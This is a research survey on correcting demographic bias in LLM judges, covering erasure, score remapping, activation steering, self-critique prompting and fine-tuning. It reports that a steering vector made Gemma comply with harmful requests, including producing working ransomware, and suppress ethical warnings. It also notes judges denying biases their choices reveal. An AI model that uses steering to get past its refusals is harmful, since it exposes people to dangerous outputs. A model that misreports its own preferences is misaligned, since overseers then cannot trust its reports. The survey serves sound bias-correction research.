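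Work from 2026 has mostly measured the bias without trying to erase it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares fourteen models and finds that the racial gap in OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.6 points in 2024, with no detectable gap in 2026. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, though steering along a direction for expertise changed them noticeably. So the consistent direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks observed does not hold for all language models. This gives erasure an advantage over subtracting a fixed amount from one group's scores, because erasure doesn't depend on which group the judge favours.

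Other models still show large effects. On Japanese résumés, the five models in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) favoured women, and telling them to ignore gender did not work for any of them. Removing the name eliminated almost all of the effect. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that eighteen models could still infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies in anonymised résumés, and that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias. Deleting group labels from a welfare judge's input might fail because the judge could likewise infer the group from other details, so an edit inside the model could still be useful.

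### From a hiring gap to an exchange rate

Converting a gap in acceptance rates into lives requires knowing how strongly the judge responds to the number of lives, N. Near 50%, a gap of 10 points is about 0.4 in log-odds. If a judge's log-odds rise by 1 for each unit of ln N, that gap means an exchange rate of exp(0.4), or about 1.5. If they rise by only 0.2, it means exp(0.4/0.2), or 7.4. A remaining gap of 2.5 points, which looks negligible in hiring, would mean a rate of 1.1 for the first judge and 1.6 for the second.

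Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, used a design that avoids this problem. They had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates who differed in their qualifications and, in most cases, their demographic group, with 70,800 pairs per model. They then fitted

log-odds of choosing the first candidate = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in years of education) + other terms

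so β/δ is the number of years of education that the model treats as equal to belonging to the group. In models trained to follow instructions, being female was worth about one extra year and being Black about eight months, while a disability cost about six months. The effects of gender, race and disability simply added up, with no significant interactions. If that held for welfare judges, developers could correct overlapping groups separately.

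An experiment on a welfare judge could replace years of education with lives. The researchers would show it pairs of outcomes that differ in both group and number, then fit

log-odds of choosing B = (a_B ln N_B + b_B) − (a_A ln N_A + b_A)

with b_A fixed at 0 and an extra term for the order of the options. They would do this once with the original judge and once with the edited one, on the same pairs. If erasure works on a judge like the running example, the rate should go from 4.95 A lives per B life at one life, and 1.97 at 100, to 1 at both. The slopes need checking as well as the offsets. In the hiring study, general skills counted for more when the candidate was female, Black or disabled, which is a difference in slope.

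A broken judge that gives every outcome a 50% chance would also produce equal curves for the groups, so the edited judge must still prefer 100 lives to 10 within each group. Another control, based on Nguyen and Tan's random subspace, is an edit of the same size in a random direction. If that edit also brings the rate to 1, the effect is not specific to the group direction. The researchers should repeat the test with several wordings, and with descriptions that only hint at the group.

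The method would be harder to apply to the eleven countries in the published rankings than to two races, because eleven group averages can differ along as many as ten directions instead of one. Each direction added to the edit risks removing other information. Karvonen and Marks tested the method only on Black versus White and male versus female, and they suggest extending it to subspaces.

### What equal treatment can hide

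Developers who want a target ratio other than one for one could combine erasure with a score remap. Once both groups share a curve, the remap only has to shift one group's scores by a constant. Developers would still need to label each outcome's group and estimate the shared slope, but they would no longer have to measure the judge's original preference.

Remapping scores can't restore facts that erasure has hidden. Someone who counts life-years wants the judge to distinguish a patient of 20 from one of 80, and erasing age would prevent that. Disability can matter too. Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that American law on race and sex centres on equal treatment, while disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, which may mean treating people differently. A clinic that can be reached only by stairs is worth less to people who use wheelchairs, but a judge that ignores disability would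 score it the same for everyone. A judge may also undervalue disabled people's lives, and complete erasure removes that mistake along with the knowledge needed to assess the clinic.

A partial edit might remove the bias while keeping some of the judge's information about the group. Karvonen and Marks aim to stop race and gender from influencing a model's decisions without necessarily erasing all its information about them. But any information that remains may still influence the score, so parity is no longer guaranteed.

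Stating the relevant facts may work better. When Wang, Shen and Thaler left out a candidate's work experience, the models penalised all three marginalised groups more heavily, apparently because they inferred the missing information. A welfare judge might similarly infer from a person's country that they are poor or young. Developers could include income, age and access needs in every description and erase only nationality, so that the judge would not need to infer those facts. This depends on the edit preserving the judge's representation of those facts, which is uncertain if the directions for nationality and poverty overlap. Developers could check by asking the edited judge whether $100 does more good for a poor recipient than for a rich one in the same country.

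## Can steering shift a judge's valuation by a chosen amount?

Complete erasure can only produce parity, so developers with a different target rate have to shift the judge's valuation of a group by a set amount. To do that, they need to know how far steering at a given strength will shift the valuation and what else it will affect. Experiments on task choices, quality scores and written replies have produced large shifts, mostly in the intended direction, but they provide much less evidence about how precisely developers can control the size of a shift.

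### Moving a choice from one end to the other

Gilg and colleagues report the largest shift. They tested their preference vector on 150 pairs of harmless and harmful tasks, steering the two tasks in each pair in opposite directions. Gemma-3-27B chose a task about 1% of the time when they steered against it at 6% of the typical activation length, and about 99% of the time when they steered equally hard in its favour. The swing was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction at the same strength had no effect, so the shift depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activations.

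The exact endpoints are less certain than they look. The researchers chose the layer in a separate test on 50 pairs, with strengths up to 5%, and extended the range to 6% only after inspecting the results for the 150 pairs. The two sets of pairs also shared some tasks.

Steering only one of the two tasks produced a swing of about 50 percentage points, roughly half as large as steering both. Upward pushes had little effect when both tasks were harmless, but worked about as well as downward ones when at least one task was harmful. A welfare judge might behave similarly. If so, correcting only one group would need a stronger push, and lowering a group the judge overvalues would be easier than raising one it undervalues.

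Although adding the vector controlled the choices, removing it hardly affected them. When the researchers erased the direction from every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Erasing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. The researchers suggest that the model computes its choice from many directions and can do without this one. For a welfare judge, this would mean that steering adds a second influence and leaves the original group preference in place. To cancel that preference, the steering would have to match it in size, and any error in measuring it would remain in the corrected rate.

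Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, steered choices about money. They had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. Each gamble it chose was then paired with a new random one. The gambles it liked best tended to survive longest, which let the researchers estimate its preferences. They then fitted weights that predict these preferences from the model's activations and used the weights as a steering vector. They made a second vector in the same way from certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts the model said it would accept in place of each gamble. A third vector was the average difference between activations for words about risk and words about safety.

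They tested the vectors on four choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against $3,000 for certain. Adding either of the two vectors fitted to the model's preferences made it more willing to gamble, and subtracting either made it less willing. The vector from the word lists had little effect. Sadeghi and Becker found that differences between averages usually steer better than probes, but they built both from the same texts, whereas these word lists contained no gambles. Developers steering a welfare judge should probably derive the vector from outcomes like those the judge will evaluate, not from lists of words such as "precious" and "worthless".

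A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that someone values as much as a given gamble. Zhu and colleagues used certainty equivalents to build a steering vector, but tested it on choices, ratings of risk and generated text. Measuring the certainty equivalents again at each steering strength would have shown how much steering changed them. Their results also suggest that settings may not carry over from one kind of answer to another. Both preference-based vectors steered choices best at layer 39, but the best layers for rating the risk of real events were 8 and 28. A strength calibrated on a judge's choices might therefore be wrong for a judge that gives grades.

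### Side effects of steering a valuation

Gilg and colleagues' vector also affects behaviour that has little to do with choosing between tasks. When they added it to every token at 5% strength, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%, and some of its answers contained working ransomware. Subtracting it reduced compliance from 100% to 70% on harmless requests and to 35% on sensitive ones. When they asked the model to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it answered 0 at one end of the steering range and 12 at the other. Steering a judge that grades on a fixed scale might also produce scores outside that scale.

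Applying the vector to only a few words limits its side effects but doesn't eliminate them. The researchers wrote nine long prompts in which a routine business request contained an ethical problem. In one, a finance chief wanted help with an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the vector to the words about the problem suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. In matching prompts with no ethical problem, subtracting the vector from the corresponding words made the model invent a problem in 49% of trials, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage of similar length instead.

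This is a serious concern for a welfare judge, though the evidence comes from business emails and applying it to welfare is an inference. Suppose developers raise the judge's valuation of group B by steering its activations on the words about B. If a plan also harms B, the steering also affects how the judge processes the description of the harm and could make the judge overlook it, in which case the correction would hurt the group it was meant to help. Developers could check for this by giving the steered judge pairs of plans that differ only in whether they harm B.

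The effect also depends on the persona in the prompt. Under six personas, including a mathematician and a slacker, steering both tasks moved the average choice from about 5% to about 95%. But when the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, adding the vector at 3% strength raised its compliance with harmful requests to 95%, compared with 45% without a persona. It also made the character's answers more evil, with no measurable increase when the model had no persona. The vector seems to strengthen whatever the current character values. Many judge prompts assign a role, such as "impartial evaluator" or "aid expert", so a strength measured under one role may be wrong under another.

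### Moving a judge's scores

Xu and colleagues steered models acting as judges, which makes their experiment closer to the welfare case. They took 4,500 questions with answers and made versions of each answer that should get the same score. The versions differed in seven ways, including length, tone, claims about what other reviewers thought, and the stated social identity of the author. Seven judges then scored all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

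Negative cues lowered the scores of all seven. With Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.6 points on average. Attributing the answer to a negatively perceived group lowered the score by 0.9 points on average, and by about 2 points on questions about social stereotypes. One of the attributions was "provided by an extremist", so this cue involves more than ordinary demographic identity. The finding is also only loosely related to group preferences, because the cue concerns who wrote the answer. A judge could distrust an author from some group and still value that group's welfare equally.

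To find a steering vector for a bias, the researchers compared activations for the original and altered answers, using only cases where the cue had shifted the score by about two points or more. They then tested steering at a single layer for three of the negative cues. Adding the vector to the activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from those for an altered answer brought the score close to the original.

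In control tests, a random direction of the same length shifted scores by at most about a tenth as much as the correct vector did. A vector for a different bias, applied at the same layer and strength, shifted them by 40% to 50% as much. So a large part of the effect isn't specific to the bias, perhaps because the vectors share a component that lowers scores in general. In a welfare judge, a vector labelled "undervalues people in country Y" might also have a large component of this kind. It could still correct the rate if developers applied it only to country Y, but that wouldn't prove they had found the source of the bias.

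Xu and colleagues also fitted the vectors on part of the data and tested them on the rest, where they kept at least 80% of their corrective effect. In the running example, the judge overvalues one B life by 1.6 in utility, which makes it equal to 4.95 A lives. If a correction closed that gap exactly on the fitting data but only 80% of it on new outcomes, the judge would still treat one B life as equal to 1.4 A lives.

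The researchers present the steering as a causal test and say they are not proposing it as a debiasing method. They tested the reverse push on answers that a cue had already made the judge mark down. They could identify these answers because they had the original versions, but a deployed judge sees only one version. Applying the same push to every answer with a cue might therefore give undeserved points to answers that had lost none. A simple predictor based on the judge's activations could help to decide when to steer, though it would still often select the wrong cases. On three sets of questions not used to fit it, the predictor ranked a marked-down case above a fair one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a language model that read only the text.

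### Switching off a preference for formatting

Sun and colleagues showed that a reward model can be steered even if it can't follow instructions. They used sparse autoencoders to switch off ten formatting features, and tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons between correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer generally has better formatting in the Easy comparisons, worse formatting in the Hard ones, and matching formatting in the Normal ones. A model whose scores didn't depend on formatting should do about equally well on all three. The table averages their results over the six models.

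| Treatment | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 41.9 |
| Ten features switched off | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 29.5 |
| Average difference subtracted directly | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | −19.1 |

Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose by 7.3 points, with individual models gaining 3.4 to 10.3. The 5.1-point loss on the Easy ones is expected, because the models could no longer rely as much on formatting to pick the correct answer. The small change on the Normal ones suggests that they could judge content about as well as before. But the correction was partial, and the gain on the Hard comparisons alone overstates it. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank by only about 30%, though some of the remaining gap may reflect other differences in style, such as length.

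The direct method uses no sparse autoencoder. It subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations from the activations for every answer. This overcorrected by a wide margin. One model, Skywork, fell to 21% on the Easy comparisons and rose to 82% on the Hard ones, so it now strongly favoured plain text. Sun and colleagues attribute the damage to directions that carry both formatting and content. The fall on the Normal comparisons supports this explanation, since the two answers there have the same formatting. But the size of the subtraction may also have contributed. The difference measured at a later layer already includes what earlier layers passed on, so subtracting it at each layer may remove the same thing several times. Testing smaller subtractions would show how much of the damage comes from the direction and how much from the size.

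The choice of features was also somewhat unstable. Skywork gained 1.4 points on the Hard comparisons when the features were chosen from 100 pairs of formatted and plain answers, 9.2 points with 500 pairs, and 6.8 with 1,000. In a separate test on 200 pairs, adding polite phrases to incorrect answers reduced Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%. That increase comes from only ten of the 200 pairs, so it is encouraging but not strong evidence that the method works for other biases.

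### Would a moral valuation be as easy to isolate?

Formatting is probably among the easiest biases to remove this way, because a program can strip the markup from a text without changing the words, which gives almost perfectly matched pairs. No similar operation changes how much a judge values a group. Replacing "Japan" with "Nigeria" also changes everything the judge associates with the country. The features that differ most would probably represent the countries, and switching those off would be a form of erasure.

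A judge's valuation probably also emerges in later layers than the formatting features, because the judge must first combine several parts of a description. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3 of 32-layer models, but Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, because their autoencoders came from the original Llama model and worked poorly in later layers, where training had changed the reward models more. In Gemma-3-27B, steering along the preference vector worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, and Xu and colleagues mostly steered from layer 15 onwards. Anyone looking for a moral valuation in a reward model would probably need autoencoders trained on that reward model.

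A valuation may also be spread over more directions. Xu and colleagues estimate that even a surface cue, such as a note about other reviewers, occupies three to five directions in a late layer. A preference for one group over another could depend on ideas about poverty, distance, danger and blame, some of which the judge needs to assess welfare.

Switching a feature off suits formatting, which should have no effect on the score. Like erasure, though, it can't be set to a target rate such as 0.8. Scaling the feature would allow finer control, but it still requires a feature that represents the valuation.

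### Steering towards a group's own views

Some researchers want a model to reflect the preferences of a population or a single user. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses PRISM, a dataset in which people with differing values rate chatbot replies. The thesis steers the text a model writes, not a judge's ratings, so its evidence about judges is indirect. It is useful here because it defines a target and measures the distance from it.

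An automated scorer rates each reply for toxicity, profanity and attacks on identity. The targets are the ratings of the reply that the person preferred, and the error is the average difference between those ratings and the ratings of the model's reply. The steering vector is the average difference between activations for preferred and rejected replies in 200 pairs. Diaconescu added it to layers 16 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, at five strengths, on 100 prompts.

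| Strength | Average error | p-value for the change | Share of the original error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0215 | – | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.0148 | 0.094 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.0164 | 0.007 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.0183 | 0.113 | 85% |
| 1.5 | 0.0189 | 0.686 | 88% |
| 2.0 | 0.0199 | 0.530 | 93% |

The weakest steering tested gave the lowest error, so the best strength may be lower still. Its average improvement was larger than at strength 0.6 but not statistically significant, perhaps because a few prompts account for much of it. At strength 2.0 the generated text collapsed into repetition, so the fairly low error there is misleading on its own. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions was unchanged at strength 0.6.

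Diaconescu reports that steering reduced errors mainly on contested prompts, by 33% on those near the boundary of harm and by 52% on safe but sensitive ones. The thesis takes this as a sign that the vector tracks people's values, but a vector that simply reduces toxicity could produce the same pattern, because replies to uncontested prompts, such as those about comfortable shoes, contain almost no toxicity to reduce. One example supports this simpler explanation. In response to a user who thought assisted suicide should be illegal, the unsteered model wrote a reply with a toxicity score of 0.118. Steering should have raised that score toward the 0.163 of the user's preferred reply, but lowered it to 0.047. A correction that reduces a judge's average error could also make some of its trade-offs worse.

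To steer for individual users, Diaconescu combined four directions, one for each kind of offensive content, using weights based on each person's ratings or choices. Diaconescu then tested whether steering raised the probability of the user's preferred reply more than that of the rejected one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Steering did so in 59.9% and 55.3% of 197 cases with the two kinds of weights, and in 54.3% with the single population vector. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so these results don't show that personal vectors work better than the shared one. Of the 13 settings tested for toxicity error, only the population vector at strength 0.6 had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

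Even a perfect vector of this kind would give a judge the exchange rate that the group's views imply, which may not be the target rate.

### How the effect grows with strength

The effect of steering generally grows with its strength over moderate ranges. Xu and colleagues found that scores shifted steadily more as they steered more strongly. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of features they switched off from 5 to 50, Skywork's accuracies on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons moved steadily closer together. In Gilg and colleagues' study, choices went from one extreme to the other and then could not shift any further.

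As steering strength increases, damage to the model's output can appear more abruptly than the intended effect. In Diaconescu's experiment, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at strength 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0. Diaconescu attributes this to errors that build up as the model continues text it has already written under steering. A judge that gives its verdict immediately should largely avoid that problem, but one that writes out its reasoning first might not. When Gilg and colleagues steered every token during open-ended writing, the share of incoherent answers rose from 11% at 7% strength to 97% at 10% strength.

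Smooth averages can also hide jumps in individual cases. Suppose the model switches abruptly from one task to the other at a different steering strength for each pair. The average over 150 pairs would still form a smooth curve. For an exchange rate, abrupt switches are harmless as long as the switching point moves smoothly. In the earlier illustration, where each unit of strength changed group B's utility by 0.4, the unsteered judge switches from one B life to the A lives when it is offered more than 4.95 of them. This switching point falls to 2.2 at a strength of −2 and to one at −4. None of these experiments measured how such a switching point changes with strength.

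Developers can't copy the number researchers call "strength" from one correction to another, partly because the same strength gives a smaller push when the vector is shorter. Diaconescu's population vector worked best at 0.3, and one set of personal vectors worked best at 10. But the personal vectors were about 27 times shorter, because their positive and negative weights partly cancelled. Multiplying strength by length gives pushes of about 0.48 and 0.59, which are much closer. Even with vectors of equal length, Xu and colleagues needed strengths from 2 to 76 for different biases and layers.

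### From strength to exchange rate

Three of the five experiments had a target of some kind, and the table compares how close each came to it.

| Experiment | What the steering changed | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | Choices between tasks | None | Choice of the steered task went from about 1% to 99% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Choices between gambles | None | More or less gambling, depending on the direction |
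| Xu and colleagues | Scores of answers with a biasing cue | The score without the cue | Close to the target on answers the cue had strongly affected |
| Sun and colleagues | Preference for formatted answers | No effect of formatting | About 30% of the gap closed |
| Diaconescu | Toxicity of replies | Toxicity of the preferred reply | 31% of the error removed at best |

None of the studies set a numerical exchange rate in advance and measured how close steering came to it. Xu and colleagues came nearest, using a search of about 100 runs of the judge to set the steering strength for each bias. However, they searched for the largest shift rather than one of a chosen size. The strength also had to keep at least 93% of the outputs valid and preserve the order of the scores well enough.

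Developers could use the same kind of search to reach a target exchange rate, by measuring the judge's rate at several steering strengths and interpolating. Suppose the running example's judge treated one B life as 1.5 A lives at a strength of −3 and as 0.67 at −5. The logarithms of those rates are about 0.4 and −0.4, so the interpolated logarithm is 0, meaning parity, at −4. Developers would then measure the rate at −4 on new outcomes, because the logarithm may not change linearly with strength. They could also reject any strength that exceeded Xu and colleagues' limits on invalid outputs and changes in order. If no acceptable strength reached the target, steering alone couldn't produce that rate.

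Steering strength may need to be set precisely, because small changes could shift a judge's valuation a lot. Gilg and colleagues' vector moved a probability from 50% to 99%, a change of 4.6 in log-odds, at a strength of 6%. Suppose a welfare judge's log-odds changed linearly with strength at the same rate, and rose by 1 for each unit of ln N, where N is the number of lives. Each percentage point of strength would then multiply or divide the exchange rate by about 2.2. A strength of 2.1% would correct the running example's bias at one life, but an error of half a percentage point would leave the rate off by a factor of 1.5.

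Measuring the rate that precisely also takes a lot of data if the judge answers only "A" or "B". For outcomes near the switching point, about 400 answers are needed at each strength to get the rate's standard error down to 10%. If the judge's log-odds rose by only 0.2 for each unit of ln N, about 10,000 would be needed. Reading the judge's probabilities directly avoids this noise but not the differences between wordings, which were much larger than 10% for GPT-4o.

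## Do the corrections hold on new prompts, new groups and new versions of the judge?

Developers fit a correction to one set of outcomes, under one prompt, with one version of the judge. The correction then has to work on other texts, including those an agent learns to write during training, without changing how the judge values groups it wasn't meant to affect. Developers who measured only the rate they set out to change would miss many of the ways a correction can fail.

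### A test for a targeted correction

A better check is to measure the exchange rate between every pair of groups before and after the correction. The invented table below adds groups C and D to the running example. The uncorrected judge gives one life in C the same value as one in A, and one life in D the same value as one in B. The developers want to lower B's value to A's. One correction changes only B's value, and the other also lowers C's.

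| Exchange rate | Before | Only B changes | C changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lives per B life | 4.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C lives per B life | 4.95 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| D lives per B life | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A lives per C life | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| A lives per D life | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| C lives per D life | 4.95 | 4.95 | 8.25 |

Three of the six rates involve B, so they have to change even if the correction works perfectly. One of them moves away from parity. The judge used to value B and D lives equally, and now counts one B life as a fifth of a D life, because nobody has corrected D. A correction of B is therefore targeted if it changes every rate involving B by the intended factor, here 4.95, and leaves the other rates unchanged within measurement error. The correction in the last column fails this test because a C life now counts as 0.6 A lives, but developers who measured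 only A and B would see a perfect result.

How easily this happens depends on where the correction acts. Remapping B's scores or steering only the words about B can't affect a comparison between A and C unless someone mislabels C as B. An edit that acts on every text is riskier, because the activations for texts about C may lie partly along B's direction. When B and C appear in the same comparison, even steering only the words about B can affect how the judge processes the words about C.

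Eleven countries make 55 pairs. Even if a correction had no unintended effects, testing each pair at the usual 5% significance level would flag about three of them by chance, so the developers need to adjust for multiple tests.

### What steering one value does to the others

The closest published tables cover behaviours and values rather than exchange rates. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so developers still need the table even when the directions for B and C are dissimilar. The paper also proposes a way to predict the largest side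 effects, which could help developers decide which pairs to measure first.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built a table of how steering a model towards each of 20 human values changed its choices on questions about the other 19. They derived each value's steering vector from about 180 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair expressing the value and the other neutral. They used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges values in a circle. Compatible values, such as caring for one's own group and concern for all people, are close together, and conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, are far apart.

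Vectors based on differences between activations tended to strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposing ones. Vectors optimised to produce the desired answers followed this pattern weakly on Qwen3.5-9B and tended to reverse it on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that the optimised vectors work through shortcuts that don't reflect what the values mean.

That may be right, but the two kinds of vector also differed in strength. On Llama, three of the four activation-based methods raised the intended value by 18 to 20 percentage points, while no optimised vector raised it by more than 7.5. Stronger steering could by itself produce a clearer pattern. Across all methods and both models, the agreement between the vectors and Schwartz's circle predicted orderly side effects better than the size of the intended effect did, but on one of the two measures the correlations differed by only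 0.06. The entries are also noisy, because with about 20 test questions per value, one changed answer moves an entry by 5 points.

Abootorabi and colleagues treat orderly side effects as a good sign because they suggest that the vector has captured the value's meaning. In a correction, these side effects can still be unwanted. If a judge relates poor countries to each other in the way it relates compatible values, lowering its valuation of one country could also lower its valuation of the others, though this is an inference from values to groups.

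Their analysis also makes an adjustment to the table that developers shouldn't copy in full. It subtracts from each entry the average effect of the entry's steering vector and the average change in its target value. The first subtraction would do little harm with exchange rates, since moving all groups equally changes no rate. The second would hide the problem of a group losing value no matter which group the developers steer.

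### New tasks and several vectors at once

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work from 2024 that found steering vectors can be unreliable. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), however, found that the best layer for steering was much the same across many datasets in each of two chat models.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing styles in two models with seven to eight billion parameters. They tuned the layer and strength of each vector on short questions, requiring an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. Styles that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone or bullet points, worked best. Rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, was among the worst in both models. A preference for one group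 may be more like rhyme, since it matters only where the text mentions that group.

The researchers then applied the vectors to summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, but the tweet style became stronger in both models. The size of these changes is uncertain because a different model graded the new tasks on a different scale. Still, the uneven pattern suggests that corrections to exchange rates might also weaken by different amounts for different groups. If a correction lost the same share of its effect for every group, one adjustment of strength could repair it, but if the losses differed, every group would have to be measured again.

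Subbiah and colleagues also applied two vectors at once. Average expression of the two styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with using each vector alone, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. Removing the overlap between the two directions before adding them didn't solve the problem. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47 for average expression and 37 for coherence. Scaling the vectors to the same length and averaging them kept the text far more coherent, but one style often dominated the other.

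With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the intended styles, partly because the vectors are averaged. If the overall strength stays fixed, each of the four vectors is applied at only a quarter of that strength, and the researchers note that the strength probably needs to rise with the number of vectors. Developers who correct ten countries against an eleventh would face a milder version of this problem, because comparing two countries requires at most two vectors, each acting on different words. But a plan that affects all eleven countries would require ten vectors at once.

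### From simple sentences to moral dilemmas

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) reports transfer to test prompts that differ more from the training prompts. The method starts with 800 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest". Training finds a change to the model that moves its activations one way at a setting of +1 and the opposite way at −1, while penalising incoherent output. Clark tested the result on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. On Gemma-3-1B, the method scored 6.9 times as high as simple prompts on a measure of how well each moved answers in both directions.

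That ratio partly reflects a weakness of the prompts. A model told to be dishonest may refuse and answer honestly anyway, which counts against prompting, but a welfare judge doesn't need to play a dishonest character. Clark also acknowledges that the comparison leaves out more elaborate prompts written by a language model. The results cover only honesty. They varied considerably between training runs, and the larger models needed more trial and error.

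Steering with a direction extracted directly from the activations failed entirely on the same dilemmas, and this result is more relevant to developers who want to avoid training. AntiPaSTO trains a small addition to the model's weight matrices, so it lies somewhere between steering and fine-tuning. Its results suggest that a change learned from simple sentences can carry over to harder moral questions, but not that a plain steering vector will.

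### When the judge changes

A steering vector found in one model may not represent anything in another. If the new judge's activations have a different number of entries, the old vector can't be added to them. Vectors sometimes work across closely related versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between base, instruction-tuned and specialised versions of the same model, and most of them still helped. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), vectors that represent an instruction worked almost as well in three base models as in the instruction-tuned versions they came from.

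However, improving performance is an easier test than matching an exchange rate. Suppose the running example's judge is updated, its uncorrected bias stays the same, and the old vector keeps 70% of its effect. One B life would then equal 1.6 A lives instead of one. The update may also change the bias, as happened between the 2023 and 2024 OpenAI models whose racial gaps in hiring pointed in opposite directions. An update therefore requires measuring the judge's exchange rates again, computing a new vector, and searching again for the layer and strength.

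Developers can build some kinds of steering into a model's weights, but later training can undo the effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to strengthen a direction for brevity, which cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary example answers. Three kept the whole effect, one kept 29%, and one went back to its original length. Fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the edit in every model, so an intact edit doesn't show that the correction still works. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the steered behaviour again after any further training.

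A score remap can fail after an update that leaves the judge's preferences unchanged. Suppose a new version of the running example's judge adds 5 to every score. Its exchange rates stay the same, but the old remap still subtracts 1.6 from each B score and multiplies the result by 1.25, which turns the extra 5 points into 6.25. B outcomes now score 1.25 too high relative to A outcomes, and one B life equals about 3.5 A lives. Refitting the remap removes the error, but the developers have to know that the judge has changed. A company that hosts a judge might update it without notice, so the developers should regularly rerun a fixed set of comparisons. With an open model, which steering requires anyway, they can decide when to update.

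The table compares what each correction needs, including the two alternatives to steering and remapping.

| Correction | Data needed | Access needed | Extra work for each judgment | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Comparisons to test the wording | Text only | Very little, or further passes for self-criticism | Test again |
| Score remap | Judgments for each group at several numbers of lives | Scores and group labels | Labelling the outcome | Refit each group's curve |
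| Steering | Matched texts for the vector, and exchange rates at several strengths | The model's activations | Finding the words to steer, unless the edit acts on every word | Find the vector, layer and strength again |
| Fine-tuning | Many examples of the desired judgments | The weights, or a company's training service | None | Train again |

Steering toward a target rate takes more data than fitting a remap. To build the vectors alone, Subbiah and colleagues generated about 5,000 responses per style before filtering. Steering can still be worth the extra work for plans that affect several groups.

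### Asking the judge to correct itself

Prompting is the easiest alternative. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of it on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. In the first, the prompt includes a warning about a particular bias. In the second, the judge decides, critiques its decision for signs of the bias, and decides again. The tests covered seven biases, including preferences for long answers, invented citations and a confident tone.

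Self-criticism improved accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. The largest gain was for Gemma's preference for long answers, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. The warning helped most with invented citations, raising Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8% and Claude's from 78.8% to 90.6%. But it lowered accuracy in seven of the 21 combinations, by at most 1.8 percentage points, so it was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests.

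Self-criticism was also weak against the invented citations. Of the 106 cases that Claude first got wrong, it got 28 right after criticising itself and 62 right when warned in advance. When criticising itself, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its original decision was unbiased. A group preference could be even harder to catch, because a welfare comparison may contain no false statement, and GPT-4o sometimes denied preferences that its choices showed.

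Yin and colleagues didn't test preferences between groups of people, and all but one of their tests had a known correct answer. In hiring, anti-bias instructions that worked with simple prompts failed once the prompts included realistic details. The developers could put a target in the prompt, such as counting one B life as 0.8 A lives, but they would still need the table of exchange rates to check whether the judge's choices matched it.

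### Fine-tuning towards an assembly

The citizen-assembly experiment by Mazeika and colleagues shows how far retraining can move many preferences at once. They fine-tuned a model on the simulated assembly's votes, and its agreement with the assembly when comparing outcomes rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But utility maximisation, which is how often the model answers an open-ended question with the available outcome to which it assigns the highest utility, fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

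The drop would be more worrying in an agent than in a judge that only compares outcomes. But neither 90.6% agreement nor a high correlation between utilities establishes an exchange rate, because a judge can get comparisons between very different numbers of lives right and still value one group at several times the target.

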